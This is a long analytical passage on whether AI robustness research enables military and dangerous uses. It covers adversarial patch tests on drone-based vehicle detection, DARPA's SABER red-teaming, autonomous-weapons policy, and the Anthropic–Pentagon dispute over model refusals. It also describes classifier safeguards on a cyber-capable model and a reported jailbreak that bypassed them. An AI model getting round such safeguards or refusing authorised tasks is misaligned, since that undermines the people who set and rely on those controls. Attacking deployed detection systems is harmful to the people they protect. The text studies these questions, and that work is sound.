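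The military route is clearer. Turek said that DARPA had given GARD tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which could adapt them to defence needs. IBM worked with that office's testing programme to make HEART, a military version of ART. HEART contains a selection of ART's methods, guides, records of test quality and an interface for people who do little programming. *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation* gives drones and surveillance as examples of HEART's intended uses, and HEART's *DoD Tutorial* calls protecting models against attack "a matter of national security". DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, also directs readers to GARD's tools.

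The software and testing methods therefore transferred, which the enabling argument depends on. Military money did not create ART, and because the library is public, a boycott of defence funding would not have stopped armed forces from using it. Turek added that commercial products are sometimes the most efficient way to bring new technology into the armed forces.

It is less clear that the protection itself transfers. HEART helps testers find weaknesses, which then still have to be fixed. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020) reports that most defences that work well on images and spam have had limited success in protecting computer networks. A defence that works on photographs of animals may need substantial changes before it helps a system that processes radar data or network traffic.

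Shipp and colleagues came from army laboratories, the National Security Agency and other defence bodies. They wrote on behalf of the Adversarial AI Working Group, which let US defence and intelligence organisations share findings and avoid duplicating research. Its first three topics were the overlap between robustness and trustworthy AI, the security of whole systems, and the weaknesses of different kinds of model. Its members thought that researchers had focused too much on the model and neglected the rest of the process, such as where the training data came from.

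The agenda for the group's first workshop shows that its organisers were thinking about adoption (A2IWG, 2020). One question on the agenda was how robustness tests should fit into the formal approval a system needs before use. The organisers also did not want test results to steer decision-makers "away from good products when the risk is acceptable". They evidently saw that testing could delay the use of AI as well as justify it.

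### RAND's attempt to hide a Jeep

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US military, concluded that attacks designed to hide objects posed less risk to US defence applications than academic research implied. The study draws on work up to 2022, so it predates many current models and attacks.

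The team imagined US forces using cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications to search for a valuable enemy asset. AI would sort the material, and a person would check anything it found. The enemy could change physical objects or its own transmissions. They ruled out tampering inside US computers, because an enemy with that access would have more destructive options.

For the main field test, the researchers drove a Jeep around a remote property while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They attached printed patches to the Jeep, placed others on the ground, and gave the attacker full knowledge of the three detection models. In a digital simulation, the patches cut detection almost to zero. Outdoors, the patches could stop the models from locating the Jeep correctly when the drone flew low, but they had little effect above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve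 the pattern. The researchers estimated that a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field to work against a real surveillance aircraft, which might be 250 kilometres away.

Video makes hiding harder still. Even if a patch worked in 99% of frames, at 30 frames per second the AI would identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds on average, often enough to track it. But if the patch's failures came in clusters, for example whenever the vehicle turned, it could stay hidden for longer between clusters.

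The team also ran computer tests, with the scores shown below in per cent. The radar score combines finding a vehicle and identifying its type, and the other scores are the share of correct answers.

| System | Manipulation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph classifier | Pixel changes, attacker knows the model fully | 73 | 8 |
| Photograph classifier | Pixel changes, attacker knows neither the model's design nor its training data | 73 | 18 |
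| Radar vehicle detector | Simulated metal reflectors on the vehicles | 57 | 32 |
| Speaker identification | Noise calculated to fool AI | 82 | 70 |
| Speaker identification | Ordinary static | 82 | 56 |
| Speaker identification | Lower sampling rate | 82 | 32 |

Zhang and colleagues gave several reasons for reassurance. An attacker needs a lot of information and can't control the sensor's distance or angle. Defenders can also adapt. When the team retrained the radar detector on images with reflectors, its score recovered to 56%. Simpler tricks may also work better, as ordinary static and a lower sampling rate did against speaker identification. Finally, a patch that fools a camera won't fool a radar, so a system that combines sensors is harder to deceive.

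Some of this evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. None of the three detection models had a category for Jeeps, and two were not made for desert conditions, so the field test may not represent a well-prepared military system. The calculated noise came from an attack on transcription software, so its poor result against speaker identification is unsurprising. The researchers pointed to a newer audio attack that succeeded 70% to 100% of the time when played through the air in a laboratory. They also left out decoys, which make an AI detect targets that aren't there and waste the time of people who check them.

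Combining sensors can also fail. RAND gives the example of a fatal self-driving car accident in which two of the three types of sensor failed to recognise the same pedestrian. Secrecy gave little protection in the photograph test, where an attacker with no inside information still cut accuracy to 18%. RAND nevertheless advised the armed forces to guard their models and training data, because each detail an attacker lacks makes an attack slower and more expensive. The working group's agenda had dismissed defence through obscurity as "not viable".

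### SABER

DARPA was less confident than RAND when it opened Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) to bidders in 2025. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, nobody has demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings, and the risks to battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". The lack of demonstrations fits RAND's finding, but it could also mean that few people have tried.

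SABER will pay a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack existing military systems under realistic conditions. The attackers may combine physical changes, adversarial examples, hacking and electronic warfare. RAND mostly studied one sensor at a time and set hacking aside, so SABER should test combinations that RAND's study could not rule out. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages SABER and co-wrote the working group's paper, said in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that researchers had not fully explored how an enemy could combine different methods.

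*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes two planned exercises of nine months each. In one, a red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the other, the red team tries to make a drone fail on reconnaissance or strike missions. Developers are giving such drones more autonomy so they can continue when an enemy jams the link to the operator, which makes the AI's perception a more important target.

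The programme scores the red team with the formula

R = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

P is the share of normal performance that the system keeps under attack. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, each adjusted to a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to 1. If an attack halves the vehicle's average speed (P = 0.5), with T = 0.4, C = 0.6 and equal weights, R is 2. The goal for the last experiment in each exercise is an R 40% above its starting level, or 2.8 in this example. The red team could achieve much of that increase by making the attack quicker and cheaper to prepare, without doing more damage. This suits a programme meant to find out whether attacks are practical, since RAND's main doubt was whether they are.

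Unlike GARD's contractors, SABER's develop attacks rather than defences. The same skills would presumably be useful against an enemy's AI, so armed forces have a reason to pay for this research even if it never makes their own systems more robust. Bastian also told bidders that no adequate tools existed for such testing, and apparently gave ART as an example. A library good enough for testing models in a laboratory may be of limited help on a battlefield.

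The contracts are recent and small by military standards. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million award. BidPulsar, which tracks public contracts, lists about $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin, dated 1 February 2026. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May, so full results are unlikely before 2028. They will also provide little information about military language models, which DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) excludes from the programme.

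### If attacks rarely work in the field

RAND's finding weakens the argument that robustness research enables armed forces to deploy systems that search for hidden objects. If enemies can seldom fool these systems in practice, attacks cause few of their failures, and a defence against attacks barely lowers the overall chance of failure. Such a defence would give armed forces little new reason to deploy the systems. The research would also have smaller benefits, because it would prevent few accidents.

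But armed forces act on what they believe the risk to be, and DARPA considers it unknown. If SABER's red team finds that attacks are slow, costly and ineffective, that reassurance could lead to more deployment than any new defence would. If the team can stop vehicles cheaply, commanders may hold back similar systems until someone finds a remedy, and robustness research would then matter as much as the enabling argument implies.

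Armed forces may also deploy AI systems that are not robust. Bastian told bidders that AI-enabled battlefield systems were already in use without anyone knowing the risks, which seems to conflict with CSIAC's rule that resilience must come first. Zhang and colleagues point out that the US military has previously adopted technology that it knew an enemy could defeat. In the Second World War, each side kept introducing radio and radar devices while the other worked on countermeasures. The advantage went to whichever side was quicker to notice that a device had stopped working and replace it. An armed force that treats AI the same way may value fast software updates more than a model that nobody can fool.

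## Does unreliability keep AI out of weapons?

The enabling argument assumes that operators avoid some dangerous uses of AI because it is unreliable. Fully autonomous weapons are the clearest test of this assumption. They select and engage targets without a human decision for each engagement, so the person who switches one on may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) points out that many military drones are not fully autonomous, because a remote operator makes the decisions, and that some autonomous weapons use no AI.

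Unreliability deters some people from putting AI in weapons. In February 2026, a leading AI company refused to let its models run fully autonomous weapons because the models were not reliable enough, and US policy requires such weapons to pass demanding tests. But armed forces also use AI that makes many mistakes, and several objections to autonomous weapons would apply even if the weapons made no mistakes.

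### Which objections would a reliable weapon answer?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has warned that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit, which makes it difficult to obey the rules that protect civilians. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (2017) that machines do well at tasks with clear rules and good sensor data but poorly when they have to reason under uncertainty, as they often would in combat. An enemy could also use deception to make a weapon attack the wrong target or none.

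Engineers could in principle answer these objections. A critic concerned only with error would have little left to object to if a weapon identified its targets correctly in bad weather, in unfamiliar places and against an enemy trying to fool it.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin went further and argued that reliable machines might spare civilians. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he pointed out that soldiers sometimes kill unlawfully out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has confirmed the target. Arkin cited a US military survey in which about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq said they had mistreated civilians. He claimed that robots might eventually behave better than people, and he later supported a moratorium until they met that standard. If he is right, robustness research could reduce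 the harm of war by helping to replace human soldiers with machines that behave better.

However, a robot that never disobeys would also carry out an order to massacre civilians, which some soldiers would refuse. Arkin proposed preventing this with a built-in component that blocks unlawful attacks. The component protects civilians only if the people who control the weapon can't or won't remove it.

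Other objections do not depend on error. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that letting a machine decide to kill may violate human dignity even if it chooses lawful targets. He also warned that governments might go to war more readily if they did not have to risk their own soldiers. More dependable weapons would make this problem worse. The UN human rights office has raised the danger that armed groups and criminals could get hold of weapons that target people, and greater dependability may worsen that too.

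The UN human rights office is concerned about who would be held responsible for an unlawful attack, a problem that greater reliability would only partly solve. A court can convict a soldier but not a machine, and it may be unable to convict a commander or programmer who neither intended nor foresaw what the machine did. A commander who knows what a reliable weapon will do has less excuse for the result. But the remaining failures would be rarer and perhaps harder to foresee, so their victims might have even less chance of holding anyone responsible.

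The ICRC makes both kinds of objection. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the ICRC wants a binding treaty with one ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, another on those that directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. Better engineering could make an anti-tank weapon predictable enough to avoid the first ban, but a weapon designed to kill people would still be illegal under the second, however reliable it became.

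### Two more years of talks

No such treaty exists. The most likely route to one is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. At their Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, its members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

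The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting formal negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* notes.

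The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. It pointed out that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

Existing law requires anyone who attacks with these weapons to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. A weapon that often mistakes civilians for soldiers would be very hard to use legally, so unreliability is already a legal obstacle. But no treaty specifically forbids a fully autonomous weapon that works well, and some of the countries most able to build one oppose such a ban. In those countries, making the weapons more reliable could remove one of the main legal objections to using them.

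### What US policy requires

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It allows fully autonomous weapons, but three senior officials must approve most new ones before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them.

Reliability is central to the directive. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt and use feasible countermeasures. Developers must make weapons that use AI resilient to adversarial attacks and spoofing. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or ask its operator for further input. An approved weapon needs a new review if its designers modify it and expect substantially different enemy countermeasures. DOT&E likewise lists proven reliability under realistic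 conditions among the requirements.

On paper, then, weak robustness can keep a weapon out of service, and research that helped the weapon pass these tests would bring it closer to use. This is the strongest official support for the enabling argument's first premise, that unreliability holds back harmful uses.

In practice, the directive may be less of a barrier. It exempts some defensive weapons from the senior review, including operator-supervised systems that shoot down incoming missiles to protect a base or a crewed ship. It does not cover cyber weapons. It also makes an official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability but does not state them, so officials have to decide how much confidence is enough.

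The requirement for human control is vague too. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not make clear what level is appropriate or who decides. The organisation concluded that the policy makes it easier for the United States to keep developing autonomous weapons, as long as developers follow existing law and procedures.

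The text may soon change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update within 90 days in June 2026 and asked for annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) observed in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. It is unclear whether the department has since issued the update.

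In the memorandum, Trump told agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers to deploying it quickly, but also to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable and robust, and to prioritise research on both qualities. The memorandum defines a robust system as one that maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including conditions it was not designed for. This definition does not mention adversaries, although the memorandum elsewhere includes adversarial attacks among the incidents agencies must prepare for.

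### Anthropic's refusal

The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) shows that reliability can matter to a supplier as well as to an army. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, held a $200 million contract with the department and was the first leading AI company to put models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

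Anthropic gave its account of how the dispute began in a later court filing, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. By this account, the department started using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September 2025, it insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

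Anthropic's chief executive gave different reasons for keeping the two restrictions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote on 26 February that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and that using them this way would endanger American soldiers and civilians. He had offered to work with the department on research to make the systems more reliable, but it had not accepted. He added that, without proper oversight, fully autonomous weapons could not be relied on to show the judgement of trained troops, and that they needed guardrails that did not yet exist.

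If the research he offered succeeded, his main objection would no longer apply, because it concerned only what the systems could do at the time. He would still want guardrails, but engineers and officials could in principle provide them. Anthropic might then supply models for fully autonomous weapons, which it currently refuses to do. That would make it one of the careful participants that, according to the enabling argument, better robustness would draw in.

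People who worry mainly that AI weapons will fail would welcome robustness research as a way to protect soldiers and civilians, but for those who think machines should never decide to kill, it would help build the weapons they oppose.

Robustness to attack would solve only part of the problem. A language model that misreads a clear report is unreliable even if no enemy is present. Amodei did not say how much of the unreliability came from ordinary mistakes and how much from possible deception.

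Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle. He called it "incompatible with democratic values" and did not suggest that better technology would make it acceptable. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. A capable AI could combine these scattered records into a full picture of almost anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. The harm would increase as the AI got better at this. In the harm model's terms, he objected to autonomous weapons because of failure harm and to surveillance because of intended-use harm.

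The principle has limits, since Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. He may also have had reservations about autonomous weapons that he left unstated, because a military customer would probably accept doubts about reliability more easily than a moral objection.

### Why the department saw refusal as unreliability

According to Amodei, the department replied that it would contract only with companies that accepted any lawful use. It threatened to remove Anthropic's models from its systems and to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation it had never applied to an American company. On 27 February, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they intended to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth made the formal decision on 3 March. The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days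 and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

The department had its own concern about reliability. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports from the court's opinion that Anthropic can train Claude to refuse particular tasks, and that its restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the department had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation overseas. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the appeals court later accepted that a critical defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" as expected.

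Amodei and the department were therefore worried about different failures. He feared that a model would attack when it should not, while the department feared that it would refuse an order to act. Both count as failures if reliability means doing what the operator intends. A company could fix the refusals by removing a restriction, without making the model better at recognising a target. A weapon could then be more reliable in the department's sense but just as likely to hit a school by mistake.

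The June memorandum made the department's concern general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, prevent its use or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant temporary exceptions. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, said after the appeals ruling that soldiers would "sleep better" knowing no company could insert its opinions into the chain of command.

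This policy would also make Arkin's proposal harder to implement if a supplier controlled the component that blocks unlawful attacks. The department demanded only lawful uses, so in theory it has no reason to remove such a component. But it might not trust a company's software to decide in combat which orders are lawful.

### Two rulings under two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, it challenged its designation as a supply chain risk under a law that defines such a risk as possible sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". District Judge Rita Lin set that designation aside on 27 August 2026. She found that the law's definition did not cover a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. She also ruled that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech, according to press reports that The Vanguard USA cites.

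In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the ban while it considered the second case, which concerned a 2018 law on government purchases. The court was reluctant to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict" when the harm to Anthropic seemed mainly financial, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*.

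On 25 September, the court upheld the ban by two votes to one, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was a form of manipulation. He had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the law depended on what the company did.

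Katsas also rejected the claim that the department had punished Anthropic for its views. The majority judged that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. Henderson replied that Congress had wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage. She did not believe Congress had meant to cover an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its products.

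Neither ruling decided whether Claude was reliable enough for a fully autonomous weapon. The appeals majority said the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance the competing risks. A supplier may still judge its own model too unreliable, but the appeals ruling lets the department exclude the supplier for building that judgement into the product.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, either through the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision at that point.

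The ban limits what we can learn from the dispute about the enabling argument. Anthropic's doubts kept its models out of one use, but the department can turn to suppliers that accept its terms. More reliable models would bring in a reluctant supplier, but that may add little if other suppliers are already willing.

### Armed forces already use AI that makes mistakes

Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, uses AI to find possible targets in images and other sensor data. According to military figures that Bloomberg published in 2024, soldiers in one army corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures may not describe the current system, but they show that the army used AI that was much less accurate than its soldiers.

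Maven's attraction was speed. One operator told Bloomberg that he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with it, compared with 30 without it. That leaves 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes.

Human review makes an inaccurate system more useful. As a rough illustration, suppose that 40% of Maven's identifications are wrong and that a reviewer catches 84% of the mistakes. About 6% of all identifications would then be mistakes that get past the reviewer. If haste reduced the share caught to half, the figure would be 20%, and without a reviewer it would be 40%. Unreliability is therefore less of an obstacle to using AI in targeting than to removing the human reviewer, which is where robustness research may matter most.

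US forces also used Maven in their 2026 war with Iran. During the war, a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab killed an estimated 120 children, and the Pentagon announced an investigation. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, mentions the strike but does not connect it to AI, so the report can't serve as evidence of how often Maven was wrong.

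According to the same report, the Pentagon approved a revision of the US military's targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Humans had previously initiated actions, but the new text anticipates systems in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. It adds that the speed of war and the progress of rivals may require "completely autonomous systems". Such competition could push armed forces to remove the human before the AI is reliable enough to work alone.

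The Pentagon denied that it had reached that point. An official told Bloomberg that a human was always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI did not select or strike targets autonomously. The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. Elsewhere, according to activists cited by CNA, drones able to strike independently have already appeared in a few conflicts but are not widely used. Public information often does not show how much a human was involved in a particular attack.

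A new US command may increase the pressure to deploy. In September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that its organisers want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. They described its mission as rapidly building large numbers of affordable unmanned systems and "winning the cost exchange", meaning destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheaper weapons. Many of these systems may still have human operators.

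An army may accept a high failure rate from cheap, uncrewed drones because it loses little when one crashes or misses. It considers the harm to civilians hit by mistake only if law, politics or conscience leads it to. Better robustness would probably not lead such an army to use many more drones, but it could make each one more likely to hit its intended target and less likely to hit the wrong one.

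### Meeting a safety threshold or lowering it

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the military use of AI is advancing because its promoters are lowering safety thresholds instead of meeting them. If they are right, armed forces can use AI without waiting for robustness research to succeed.

They compare AI with nuclear power. In traditional safety engineering, society first decides how much risk it will accept for a particular use. Engineers then make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system stays within that limit. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered this kind of analysis during the Cold War, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought technical experts in a democracy should measure risks and let others decide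 which were acceptable.

Khlaaf and Myers West give safety integrity levels as an example of a strict threshold. Engineers use these levels to state how often a safety system may fail when it is needed.

| Safety integrity level | Permitted probability of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

Maven's 40% error rate in 2024 was four times the highest rate in the table. The comparison is rough because the levels apply to complete safety functions, while Maven only proposed targets for people to check. In the illustration above, an attentive reviewer would cut the rate to about 6%, which meets the least strict level, but a hurried reviewer would leave it too high for any level.

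According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies have replaced this process with general tests of what a model can do and with red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. A good score on puzzles does not show that a model can safely help choose targets. Aviation authorities, for comparison, certify specific aircraft designs rather than aircraft in general. Khlaaf and Myers West especially criticize Google DeepMind for using a safety case to set its own safety limit, when the case should show that a system meets a limit already set.

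The paper's main military example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon created to work out how to evaluate large general-purpose models for defence. The task force adopted the capability-testing approach and ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". The US Navy's chief information officer had not recommended commercial models for operational use, warning that they had inherent security vulnerabilities. According to the paper, haste endangers the armed forces themselves, because vulnerable models give enemies new ways to attack the systems connected to them.

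The example shows that the Pentagon changed how it tests models, but not that officials approved a weapon that would have failed the older tests. Directive 3000.09 still requires realistic testing against adaptive enemies. Khlaaf and Myers West also wrote before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which the company refused a use because the technology was not reliable enough. They would probably not consider such a refusal a proper safeguard, because they object to technologists deciding how much risk is acceptable. They want that decision made through broad democratic deliberation, whereas the appeals court gave it to the president and the secretary of war.

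Khlaaf and Myers West also reject Arkin's standard, which would allow a robot that behaved better than human soldiers. They argue that average human performance is the wrong threshold because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Two systems with the same error rate can differ greatly in practice if one makes scattered mistakes and the other makes the same mistake everywhere at once. An enemy who discovers how to trigger such a mistake can repeat it, so a weapon could outperform soldiers in ordinary tests and still be more dangerous to civilians in war.

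## Do stronger safeguards allow the release of more dangerous models?

Stronger safeguards allowed this in 2026, when two leading AI developers held back models with exceptional hacking ability, then released them to the public after strengthening their safeguards. These safeguards have to be robust to users who try to get around them, whereas a weapon has to be robust to an enemy who wants it to fail at its task. Whether the public is safer as a result depends on how well the safeguards work and on what the developers would have done without them.

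### The release rule

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published frameworks that tie a model's release to its safeguards. Anthropic uses its Responsible Scaling Policy and Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework. They work roughly like this:

1. The developer tests the model for dangerous abilities, often with safeguards switched off so that refusals do not hide what it can do.
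2. It compares the results with a written threshold.
3. If the model reaches the threshold or comes worryingly close, the developer adds safeguards and has people attack them.
4. If the developer judges that the remaining risk is low enough, it releases the model.

The table gives the main thresholds from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

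| Developer | Threshold | What a model at this level can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic | CB-2 | Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind |
| Anthropic | Cyber tier 1 | Give meaningful help with known kinds of cyberattack, but still need people for large operations |
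| Anthropic | Cyber tier 2 | Run whole operations alone and invent new methods of attack |
| OpenAI | Critical (cyber) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a goal |

The third step largely decides whether a dual-use model reaches the public, but how strong the safeguards must be is a matter of judgement. OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic is more specific about Fable 5's cyber safeguards. It doesn't expect them to be perfect, but it does expect them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

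Anthropic also says that when it already has the safeguards to keep risk low, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. This saves effort but makes the release decision depend more heavily on the safeguards. If the company overestimates them, it is less likely to have learned from a careful capability assessment that the model is dangerous.

### One model in two forms

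In April 2026, Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to Project Glasswing, a limited group of organisations that defend important software. It said that it hoped to offer equally capable models to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. On 9 June, Anthropic announced that its safeguards were robust enough. It released a new model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and gave the same model, with the cyber safeguards lifted, to Glasswing members as Claude Mythos 5.

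Fable 5's main new safeguards are classifiers that screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. For hacking, one classifier monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a more capable classifier, which helps determine whether to block it. When a request is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), this rerouting is how Anthropic could offer the model widely.

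One test shows how much hacking ability the classifiers block. Anthropic asked its models to attack part of the Firefox browser without some of its usual defences. Mythos 5 produced a complete working attack in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. While the classifiers work, a Fable 5 user gets about as much hacking help as an Opus 4.8 user. If they failed completely, the user would have a tool that succeeds about ten times as often on this test.

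Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower cyber tier and judged that it fell short of CB-2, although it called the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It still added the new safeguards because the results worried it. This was more cautious than a strict reading of its written thresholds required, but outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the thresholds alone.

Anthropic also accepted crude safeguards because it wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could. In the month before release, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. The classifiers sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones. More precise safeguards would presumably have delayed the release.

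### Why Fable 5 went offline

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. When it repeated the tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same code. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that the company said nobody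 had shown it a broad or universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is a technique for bypassing safeguards, and a universal one unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an extra classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. It also says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. This account comes from Anthropic, which had a great deal to lose in the dispute, and the government may have seen the risk differently.

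The disagreement was partly about what counts as a failure. Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. A user could therefore bypass them without getting anything dangerous, and Anthropic places the Amazon report in this category. But there was no industry standard for rating the severity of jailbreaks, so the government had no agreed threshold for intervening.

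Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four questions: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The company is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A shared scale could make release rules clearer, because a developer could promise in advance to withdraw a model after a jailbreak of a given severity.

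Anthropic later relaxed some of the restrictions. In August, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the new version's cyber safeguards block 60% less harmless work. Part of that improvement comes from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to develop ways to exploit them. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. The system card for Fable 5.1 describes cyber abilities that equal or exceed those of Mythos 5. The public therefore received a model at least as capable, with fewer restrictions on one dual-use skill.

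### Astra reaches the Critical level

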